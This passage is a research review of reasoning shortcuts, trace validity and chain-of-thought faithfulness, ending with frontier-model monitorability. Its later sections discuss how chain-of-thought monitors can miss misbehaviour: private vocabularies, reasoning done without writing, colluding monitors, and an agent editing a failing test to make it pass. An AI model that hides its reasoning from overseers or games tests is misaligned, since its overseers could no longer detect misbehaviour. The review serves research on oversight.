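Their CLUTRR example is of this second kind. Gemini extracted the family relations correctly, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop's network produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program used it to reach the right answer. A CLEVR example looks more like a shortcut. Scallop's network labelled a large sphere as small, but the question did not depend on the sphere.

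Faulty rules can make misgrounding necessary for the best training score, whereas correct rules only allow it. In the driving task, where the rules are correct, a correct extractor ties for the best score with 26 wrong ones. If the developers had forgotten pedestrians and written "stop if and only if there is a red light", a network with a correct extractor would not stop for a pedestrian unless the light was red, so it would score worse. To match the training answers, the network would have to report a red light whenever a pedestrian appeared.

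A prompted model is not subject to this pressure because nobody adjusts it to fit the program's answers. It also loses less accuracy when the input changes slightly. When Stein and colleagues added faint noise to the leaf images, the trained system lost 11 points of accuracy and the prompted one lost 6. On handwritten arithmetic, the losses were 21 and 6 points.

These results do not show that prompted models ground their symbols correctly. Stein and colleagues do not report how often Gemini's symbols were right when its own answers were right. Marconato and colleagues cite this study as evidence that prompted language models hallucinate symbols, but the hallucinated symbols that Stein and colleagues counted came from the networks trained through the program.

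### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers later train vision-language models on final answers, usually by reinforcement learning. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back some of the risk, although a capable starting model should reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues examined GRPO, a common training method. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better responses more likely. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is about +1.2 for each right answer and −0.8 for each wrong one.

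They trained a model this way and compared its mistakes with those of the original model on WeMath, a benchmark of visual math problems. The trained model made substantially fewer reasoning errors (faulty logic or calculation) but about as many perception errors, such as misreading a label or a geometric relation.

This can be explained without reasoning shortcuts. A misreading that leads to a wrong answer lowers the reward, so training could in principle remove it. But if all five responses misread the diagram and fail, they all score the same, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. If only some fail, the reward does not show which step went wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, argue that this ambiguity is a central obstacle in training such models.

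A shortcut would appear among the correct answers. A response that misreads the diagram but still reaches the right answer receives the same +1.2 reward as one that reads it properly, so training reinforces the misreading too. Zhang and colleagues believe this happens and take the WeMath result as support. But they sorted only wrong answers, so they cannot tell from this diagnosis how many correct answers followed a misreading.

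Other error analyses are also limited to wrong answers, which an answer key is enough to identify. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, attributed 55% of the wrong answers from the model Vision-R1 to perception and 33% to logic. They also found that the model's attention to the image fell as its reasoning grew longer, and that showing it the image again at intervals improved accuracy. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51% of another model's wrong answers to misperception.

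### A checklist for perception

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PEARL, gives each training problem a perception checklist. GPT-4.1 writes short questions about the facts in the picture needed to solve the problem, with answers that a program can check, such as a number or a label. During training, the model answers the checklist five times without reasoning, and its scores are averaged to give p, a number between 0 and 1.

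If p is 0, training skips the main problem. Otherwise it multiplies the advantages on the main problem by p or 0.5, whichever is smaller. Good checklist answers also earn a separate reward with a tenth of the weight.

With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to open the gate, although the multiplier is then only 0.05. The multiplier stops rising once half the answers are right. It is the same for every response to a problem, so a lucky correct answer based on a misreading still gets the same reward as a sound one. PEARL makes the model learn less from pictures it reads badly and rewards it for reading them well, but it does not check the reading within each response.

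The table shows how each addition affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. MathVerse is a mathematics benchmark, and the version used here removes textual cues so that the model has to rely on the image.

| Training | MathVerse | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Answer reward only (GRPO) | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| With the checklist reward | 47.6 | 45.8 |
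| With looser filtering of examples, and no penalty for moving away from the base model | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| With the gate and multiplier (full PEARL) | 50.8 | 47.9 |

PEARL beat GRPO by 4.4 points on MathVerse, and 3.0 of those points came from adding the gate and multiplier. Perception errors on WeMath also fell. On the newer and stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the six-benchmark average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5.

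In neuro-symbolic terms, the checklist is concept supervision with GPT-4.1 as the annotator. It covers only the facts in GPT-4.1's questions, and it depends on GPT-4.1 reading the picture correctly. A longer checklist, built from detailed image descriptions to cover more of the picture, lowered the average from 47.9 to 45.5.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid needing labels for perception. Their model describes the image, and a second model tries to answer the question from the description alone. If the answer is right, the description earns a reward. A false description can pass this test, because it only has to be sufficient for the right answer. The digit shortcut would pass, since "a 3 and a 6" gives the right sum for a picture of a 4 and a 5.

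### Correct answers built on misreadings

Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, gave models 150 visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests and annotated the models' written reasoning by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, solving 41% (about 62 puzzles). The reasoning behind 29% of those correct answers (about 18) contained a visual perception error.

With so few answers, the true rate for puzzles like these could plausibly be from about 19% to 41%. A model that fails most of the puzzles probably also guesses on some of them, and a guess can be correct whatever the misreading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and no comparable count seems to have been published for a 2026 frontier model.

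Two other studies give similar evidence. *MathOPEval* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 correct outputs on visual mathematics. In 17 of them, the model had reached the answer through wrong reasoning, though the paper does not separate misreadings of the image from other faults. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of a model's answers did not track how often its reasoning misdescribed the image.

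A misreading in a model's written reasoning may also have had no effect on its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models whose reasoning mixes pieces of the image with text. After reinforcement learning, altering the visual part of the reasoning hardly changed their predictions, while altering the text changed them considerably. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44% of the questions in a physics benchmark correctly without any image. These models could be relying on background knowledge or on clues in the wording of the questions, neither of which requires a misgrounded concept.

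A misreading can also be a single slip rather than the repeated error that a misgrounded concept produces. To find a reasoning shortcut in a vision-language model, researchers would have to show that the model makes the same substitution across many pictures and that its answers depend on it. Kanade and Ganu's count does not test for either, but it does show that, for at least one capable model, a correct answer was weak evidence that the model had read the picture correctly.

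### Which conditions pretraining relaxes

Pretraining mainly improves two of the four conditions that determine whether shortcuts are possible, namely the coverage of the data and the training objective. Web images show pedestrians with and without red lights, so the data is missing fewer combinations, and training a model to match images with captions rewards it for telling pedestrians and red lights apart. Both improvements are uneven, as the examples of the rendered objects and the circle beside the cavity show.

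Pretraining only gives later training a better starting point. It does not make the rules of later tasks less ambiguous, so "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" distinguishes the two concepts no better for a pretrained network than for a new one. Nor does it shrink the model class. A large network can still represent the red-for-both remapping, and pretraining does not give it separate parts for traffic lights and people.

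When a pretrained model is later trained on answers, the effect on its concepts depends on the rule that derives the answers from them. If the rule is correct but ambiguous, right and wrong readings of a picture can earn the same reward, so the reward neither preserves a well-grounded concept nor corrects a bad one. If the rule is faulty, as the CLUTRR program was, the reward can change a concept from the meaning it got in pretraining. Developers who rely on pretrained concepts would therefore need to check them against the pictures again after this training, as well as checking the answers.

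## Small language models whose written steps can be checked by a program

Kanade and Ganu had to check a model's reasoning by hand to find the visual errors behind its correct answers. A program can check the reasoning behind thousands of answers if the model writes its steps in a fixed format and the program knows every quantity in the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models that solve synthetic school arithmetic problems. They measured trace validity, which is whether the written steps (the trace) correctly derive the answer from the problem posed.

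### How the program checks a trace

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built for *Physics of Language Models* to study how language models reason. Each problem states some quantities in random order and ends with a question about one. In an example from Puduppully and colleagues, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about walruses.

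All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. So 21 + 18 is 16, not 39. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter:

| Letter | Quantity | Step |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

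The generator also keeps a graph of which quantities each quantity depends on, and the program uses it for four checks. The trace must define every letter before using it. Each step must use exactly the quantities that the graph specifies. The arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end by defining the quantity in the question. The program separately compares the final answer with the true one.

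Suppose the fourth step read A + w instead of Q + w. A is also 21, so the sum would still be 16 and the answer 14. The arithmetic would be correct, but the step would add manatees where it should add salivary glands. The program can catch this error only by comparing the step with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues call such errors semantic. Other errors, such as an undefined letter or a wrong sum, can be found from the trace alone.

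### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
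| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Of those traces, share with errors visible only against the problem | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

Almost every correct answer had a valid trace at 15 operations, but nearly a third had an invalid trace at 23. Someone who could check only the trace would have caught about half of these invalid traces. The rest, about one in six correct answers at 23 operations, would have looked like sound derivations.

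Nearly all the errors visible in the trace came from text that the program could not parse. None of the invalid traces with correct answers failed because of wrong arithmetic, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught any of them.

Validity is still a good predictor of whether the answer is correct. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. Valid traces could lead to wrong answers because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them. One trace passed even though it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

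In a second run, accuracy at 23 operations was about ten points lower, but 32% of correct answers still had invalid traces, about the same as the 31.6% in the first run. Training for twice as long lowered this share only to 29%. The share does depend on how well a model handles longer problems. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of problems of this length, compared with 39.7% here, so at most 23% of its correct answers can have had invalid traces.

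### How a wrong step leaves the answer right

At 23 operations, 384 correct answers had traces whose errors were visible only against the problem. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer survived in four ways:

| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity gave the same value as the right one | 234 |
| The trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
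| The wrong value fed into the answer, which was still right | 20 |
| The trace never used the wrong value again | 4 |

In one problem, for example, a stork's thalamus count was 7 more than an owl's organ count, but the model added 7 to the owl's cell count. Both of the owl's counts were zero, so the sum was still 7.

Sometimes a wrong value feeds into a right answer. In one example, the model got the total number of animals in a park wrong. The problem defined a second quantity as 5 more than this total and asked for 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the model's answer was right. The problem's rules hid the error, much as the stop rule hides the confusion between pedestrians and red lights.

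Most of the other survivals are partly due to the design of iGSM. Every quantity is one of only 23 numbers, and zeros spread through multiplication, so about 15% of problems have the answer 0. With larger numbers and fewer zeros, a wrong reference would probably change the answer more often, making the error easier to notice.

### Swapped, shuffled and missing traces

If a correct answer can follow an invalid trace, the trace may contribute little to the answer. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training other models on damaged traces. For one model, they gave each problem a trace from an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled the words, numbers and symbols in the first part of each trace into a single unreadable block and left the rest intact. They trained another model to give the answer without a trace.

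The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The percentages in the first column are the share of each trace's sentences in the shuffled block, before rounding up to a whole number of sentences.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
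| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The models trained on swapped or shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, but the one trained on swapped traces answered 81.7% of the problems in the training range correctly. In one case it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, each with the value 0, and then correctly answered that a shark has 11 bones.

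The meaningless, swapped traces gave no benefit here and probably did some harm. The model with no trace scored 87.6%, compared with 81.7% for the swapped model, and did at least as well at every length from 1 to 15 operations.

The 81.7% does show that the model can solve short problems without written steps. Nearly half of the problems in that test needed four operations or fewer, and both models solved almost all of these. On problems that needed exactly 15 operations, both scored close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0, and only models with usable traces did much better.

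*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out two explanations for why written steps help. They may record facts and intermediate values that the model can use later, or each extra word may give the model more computation before it has to answer. The swapped traces test these explanations because they add words but no relevant facts. Even when Puduppully and colleagues matched each swapped trace to its problem by number of operations, the score was 81.4%, so extra words alone were not enough in iGSM.

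The shuffled traces are further evidence that a trace can fail the program's test and still contain most of the information needed for the answer. None of them was valid, but with 30% of the trace shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no trace. The model could still use the names and values in the shuffled block. In one example, the readable steps after the block used two values from it, 13 and 22, and both were correct.

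Something similar may happen in larger models. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on machine-written traces with wrong final answers can improve reasoning more than training on correct traces written by people. Many of the machine-written traces contain correct steps, and their style is closer to the model's own, so this result does not show that their content is irrelevant either.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

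The best evidence that meaningless traces can help comes from models trained to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell the algorithm considered and its estimated cost. A program can replay such a log and find any illegal step. In the swapped version of the training data, each maze kept its correct path but came with the log from a different maze.

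The table gives the percentage of correct paths. All the models were trained on the type of maze in the third column. The small models were trained from scratch, while Qwen3-8B was already a pretrained language model with about eight billion parameters.

| Model | Training traces | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
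| Small model | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Small models trained on the swapped logs did about as well as those trained on the correct logs, and far better than those trained on no logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues used grids with randomly placed walls, the models trained on swapped logs produced correct paths 89.1% of the time, against 56.2% for those trained on correct logs. The researchers conclude that the benefit of the logs does not come from the meaning a person would read into them.

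The results for the pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, fit this conclusion less well. Training on swapped logs raised its score from 1.3% before any maze training to 98.0%, which Valmeekam and colleagues consider largely consistent with their other results. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped logs added nothing. Correct logs were clearly better than both in the mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may already have included such mazes, so that it needed only to learn the answer format.

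Meaningless traces helped small models on mazes, but they didn't help a pretrained model on mazes or small models on arithmetic. This may be partly because the tests are hard in different ways. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that a new type of maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more steps in sequence, which makes a model depend more on what it has written.

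The maze models also produced invalid traces after training only on correct ones, and again longer traces were more often invalid. One small model was trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On mazes that needed traces in that range, 12% of its correct paths came with an invalid trace, compared with 48% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

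### Right answers after citing the wrong fact

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, moved the test to questions in ordinary English. They fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write a trace before answering. The trace names the type of question and then quotes the fact needed to answer it, so a program can check both parts. They trained some models on correct traces and others on deliberately wrong ones, always with the correct answer.

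A Llama model trained on wrong traces was asked where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University in the 1960s. It cited a job he had held at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia.

A correct answer followed an incorrect trace in 25.7% of cases on CoTemp QA (questions about overlapping events), 32.7% on MARCO (search-engine queries) and 71.5% on bAbI (simple reading exercises). These appear to be shares of all test questions. On bAbI, the answer and the trace were both correct in another 22.6% of cases, so roughly three quarters of the correct answers followed an incorrect trace.

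This is again less surprising given that, on bAbI, models trained to give only the answer scored 96.5% and 97.9%, higher than any model that wrote a trace. If a model can answer without a trace, an error in the trace need not affect the answer.

No type of training was best on every dataset. Training on wrong traces gave the best results on CoTemp QA, correct traces on MARCO, and no traces on bAbI. The advantage of wrong traces on CoTemp QA disappeared when Bhambri and colleagues repeated the test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Wrong traces then came last, with 79.3%, compared with 82.0% for correct traces and 82.9% for no traces.

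### How closely this resembles a reasoning shortcut

The manatee trace with the wrong reference resembles the digit model's "3 + 6 = 9", though the causes differ. In both, the calculation and the answer are right, and the error shows only when someone compares the symbols with what they are supposed to stand for.

Training did not penalize the digit model for reading a 4 as a 3. The iGSM model was trained on correct steps as well as correct answers, a form of process supervision, so it was penalized for writing A where the training trace has Q. Its wrong references therefore fit the training data worse than correct ones would, and they are failures to apply what it learned to longer problems.

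The errors also appear on different inputs. Marconato and colleagues describe concepts that are wrong even on familiar inputs. In iGSM, the references were almost always right on problems of familiar length but went wrong on longer ones, where many of the answers were also wrong.

A reasoning shortcut is also a habit, and a model could not score well if it made this error habitually. Replacing Q with A works in the manatee problem because the problem happens to define them as equal, but it would usually give a wrong answer in a problem where they differ.

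The last difference is that a neuro-symbolic model has to compute its answer from the concepts it reports, while a language model does not have to compute its answer from the steps it writes. A language model that writes A + w may have used Q internally. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

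Training on final answers brings the maze models closer to the conditions for a reasoning shortcut. Valmeekam and colleagues trained them further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used in the vision-language studies. For the small model that had learned from correct logs on grids with random walls, correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the path, so the logs could become less accurate without lowering the reward. But the model in the table above improved from 79.9% to 89.6% correct paths, and its logs stayed about 98% valid.

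### Two meanings of "needed"

The way the iGSM models decide which quantities to compute also resembles a reasoning shortcut. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed a quantity that the question did not need, and took this as a sign of planning. But in the training problems, the question always asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, on which nothing else depends. A model could learn to compute either "what the question needs" or "everything that leads to the end of the chain", and both rules would fit the training data equally well.

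Puduppully and colleagues separated them by keeping a problem's text the same but asking about a different quantity. At 20 operations, this change raised the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions included unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the chain to the original question, although quantities on that chain made up at most 28% of those the model could have added.

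Ye and colleagues had looked inside their own models on questions changed in this way. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether the model treats a quantity as necessary. Of the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute in medium-difficulty problems, the probe classified 51% to 68% as necessary when the question came after the problem, and about 76% to 78% when the question came first. This evidence about the computation, which a trace alone cannot give, suggests that the model's internal representation of "necessary" sometimes includes unnecessary quantities.

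The effect is small, since more than 90% of the correct solutions to changed questions had no unnecessary steps. The model had mostly learned the intended meaning, or something close to it, even though its training data did not require it to.

### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues say that their models are small and synthetic, and that extrapolating directly to frontier systems is unwarranted. They do not dispute that reading those systems' chains of thought can be useful. Bhambri and colleagues also limit their findings to the models they used and to questions that come with a text containing the answer.

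Puduppully and colleagues also argue that the simplicity of their setting makes the failures harder to dismiss. The model saw only valid traces, had no reason to conceal anything, and wrote in a format that a program could check completely. This is good reason to think that the correctness of answers and the validity of traces can diverge without any pressure to deceive. It is weak evidence of how often they diverge in a frontier model, which has far more capacity and much broader training, and seldom works with so many zeros. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test the traces of frontier models directly on unfamiliar tasks, because good results on familiar ones do not guarantee that the traces stay reliable.

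## Chains of thought in frontier models

Puduppully and colleagues could check every step of an arithmetic trace because their program stored what each letter stood for. Researchers have no such record for the reasoning of a frontier model, which may write thousands of words of free-form prose before it answers, so they test narrower properties of that text. A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail another.

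Suppose a language model driving a car writes a sentence before it stops for a child on a crossing. The sentence can mislead a reader in three ways.

| Problem | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid derivation | "The road is dry, so I must stop." | The conclusion does not follow. |
| Unfaithful text | "There is a pedestrian, so I must stop." | The model stopped because the car in front did, and would have stopped without the pedestrian. |
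| Changed meaning | "There is a red light, so I must stop." | The model uses "red light" for anything that a car must stop for. |

The "red light" sentence is a valid derivation, and it can also be faithful, since the model's decision may have depended on the concept it labels "red light". But anyone who reads the words in their usual sense learns something false about the street. Changed meaning is the direct counterpart of a misgrounded concept, and checking the logic or the faithfulness would not detect it.

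### Whether the text reflects the computation

In a common test of faithfulness, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such tests. In one, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so its measured faithfulness depended heavily on the type of hint. Another test found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. The models in both tests date from early 2025 or earlier.

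Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. If it says yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time, it probably settled on the answer before at least one of the arguments. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

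Other researchers alter the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open-weight reasoning models had minimal causal impact on their answers to maths questions. Deleting half of the steps barely hurt performance. A step with no such impact can still be true and sensible, such as double-checking a sum that was already right.

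The remaining text does seem to matter. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied three smaller models trained on R1's output. The models' answers were consistently better with the reasoning included, and the models directed substantial attention to the reasoning while writing them. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier text. High attention to the reasoning is weaker evidence that it affects the answer than changing the reasoning and seeing the answer change.

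All these studies measure faithfulness but assume that the meaning of the words is known. In a hint test, the grader looks for a recognisable mention of the hint. A model that referred to the hint in a private vocabulary would count as unfaithful, even if its text reflected the computation perfectly. The driving model that writes "red light" could do well on an intervention test, because deleting the sentence might well change its decision.

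### Unreadable text and private words

One widely discussed result about illegible reasoning turned out to be largely an artefact. The pseudonymous researcher Jozdien had DeepSeek-R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and had GPT-4o grade how hard the reasoning was to read. Much of it was gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting R1.

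| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On the questions that had produced the least readable text, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. The first host had probably set the model up badly, which damaged both its prose and its answers.

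Jozdien accepted this but added that illegible text might still help a model more than no text, even if less than readable text would. The repeat experiment did not test that. It also measured only readability, and the sentence about the red light is readable.

*The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One participant doubts that this is an efficient private code, since such a code would not repeat a word, and attributes the text to drift in a model with no incentive to write like a person. Another view is that such text resembles personal notes, which are hard for anyone but their author to follow.

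Drift and private notes have different consequences for an overseer. If the odd words are leftovers from training that do nothing, they make the text tedious but not deceptive. If "illusions" has acquired a stable new meaning, it is a misgrounded concept. If its meaning varies with context, a glossary would not help. In each case the reader can tell that something is off because the phrase looks wrong.

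OpenAI has also described chains of thought that were hard to interpret as a whole. After reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how its developers were testing it that researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

Rewording a chain of thought can test whether any private meanings in it help the model solve problems. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct chains of thought on maths problems from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained the base model to reason in the paraphrased style. If the original wording had carried information in a private code, paraphrasing would probably have destroyed it, and the model trained on the paraphrases would have done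 worse than one trained on the originals. Accuracy on MATH, a standard benchmark, barely changed, though a second way of paraphrasing gave slightly worse results. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role on MATH.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring meaning, and its result is evidence that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. But it covers one model from 2025 and one subject, in which most terms have exact definitions. Paraphrasing can also preserve an altered meaning. If a model writes "verified" about claims that it has only reread, the paraphraser would write "confirmed", the new model would learn to write "confirmed" in the same places, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

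### When a model needs the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, acknowledges that reading chains of thought lets some misbehavior through, as every known oversight method does. It still recommends using the method alongside others, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

If a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text must contain information that the answer depends on. So a model that needs many written steps to plan something harmful cannot leave them all out. The small arithmetic models needed written reasoning on the longest training problems, where models without a usable trace did little better than always answering 0.

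The argument shows that the model can use the text. It does not follow that the text means the same to a reader. Let T be the text and Y the answer. The mutual information I(T; Y) measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. Now let π be a one-to-one recoding of the vocabulary, for example one that exchanges "pedestrian" and "red light" and leaves every other word alone. Then

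I(π(T); Y) = I(T; Y)

because anyone who knows π can reverse it. A model that wrote and read its own notes in the recoded vocabulary would solve exactly the same problems, while a reader who did not know about the exchange would misunderstand every street scene. Necessity guarantees the information but leaves the key open, much as two sums left the readings of four digits open. The shuffled arithmetic traces were a real case of this gap, since the models could use text that looked like nonsense.

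It still helps the overseer a little if the information has to be in the chain of thought, because someone with enough examples whose facts are known could work out what the words stand for.

An easier check is to see whether another model can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study whether strong models write reasoning that weaker ones can follow, partly because developers may come to rely on weak models as inexpensive monitors. If a chain of thought helps a separately trained model, the meaning of the text is unlikely to be private to the model that wrote it. But two models that learned from the same machine-written text could both use an unusual vocabulary that people don't share.

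The premise also holds for fewer tasks over time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

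More recent tests by AISI suggest a sharp rise in what models can work out without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best figure for any model tested earlier was about six minutes. At the rate Redwood Research measured, such an increase would take nearly three years, although the two sets of tests are too different for a close comparison. The necessity argument gives no reason to expect a model to reveal reasoning it can do without writing.

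### The case against reading traces as reasoning

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to treating a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. They argue that a chain of thought need not have a meaning that people understand, and that any such meaning may be a by-product of imitating human text. They expect this readability to fade as developers train models more heavily on outcomes.

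Part of their evidence is the work on mazes and question answering, in which models sometimes did as well with wrong or meaningless traces as with correct ones. They add two studies of human readers. In one, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least interpretable. In the other, participants who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

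Making reasoning more readable can also reduce accuracy. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that when DeepSeek retrained it on curated English reasoning, its accuracy fell, with no measured gain in the validity of its written reasoning. They would let developers optimise the reasoning text for accuracy alone, even if it stopped looking like language. For safety-critical uses, they recommend that a third party verify the solution, at least until better evidence links the text to the model's internal computation.

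Their evidence is mainly about validity. The human studies show how people react to a chain of thought. Neither these studies nor the maze tests establish that a frontier model's words have changed meaning. The maze results are weakest for the pretrained Qwen3-8B, the model most like a frontier system.

Monitoring may not require the chain of thought to be a valid derivation. If a coding agent writes that it will edit a failing test to make it pass, that sentence is a useful warning even if the reasoning around it is faulty and rambling. Guan, Wang and colleagues state in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring the chains of thought of today's reasoning models has proven effective for detecting misbehavior. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that such connections between the text and the model's behavior are spurious. Even a spurious connection is useful as long as it predicts misbehavior,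 though researchers on both sides of the dispute think it may not last.

A verifier that checks only a model's solutions can miss errors in its reasons. The driving model that reports a red light for both red lights and pedestrians stops whenever it should, so a verifier that examined only its stops would approve it. Someone would have to look at the reasons it gives to discover that it never reports a pedestrian.

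### Newer measurements of monitorability

Guan and colleagues propose three kinds of evaluation. An intervention test changes something about the task and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect. A process test examines how the model reached its answer, and an outcome-property test checks whether the result has a particular property. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile under new training procedures, new data sources and continued scaling.

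The scores depend on the monitor as well as on the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, and lists a weak monitor, or one that colludes with the model, among the ways monitoring can fail. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another. Such a monitor might understand an odd expression that would confuse a person, or it might also use "verified" too freely. A good score would then be weak evidence of what a human reader could learn from the text.

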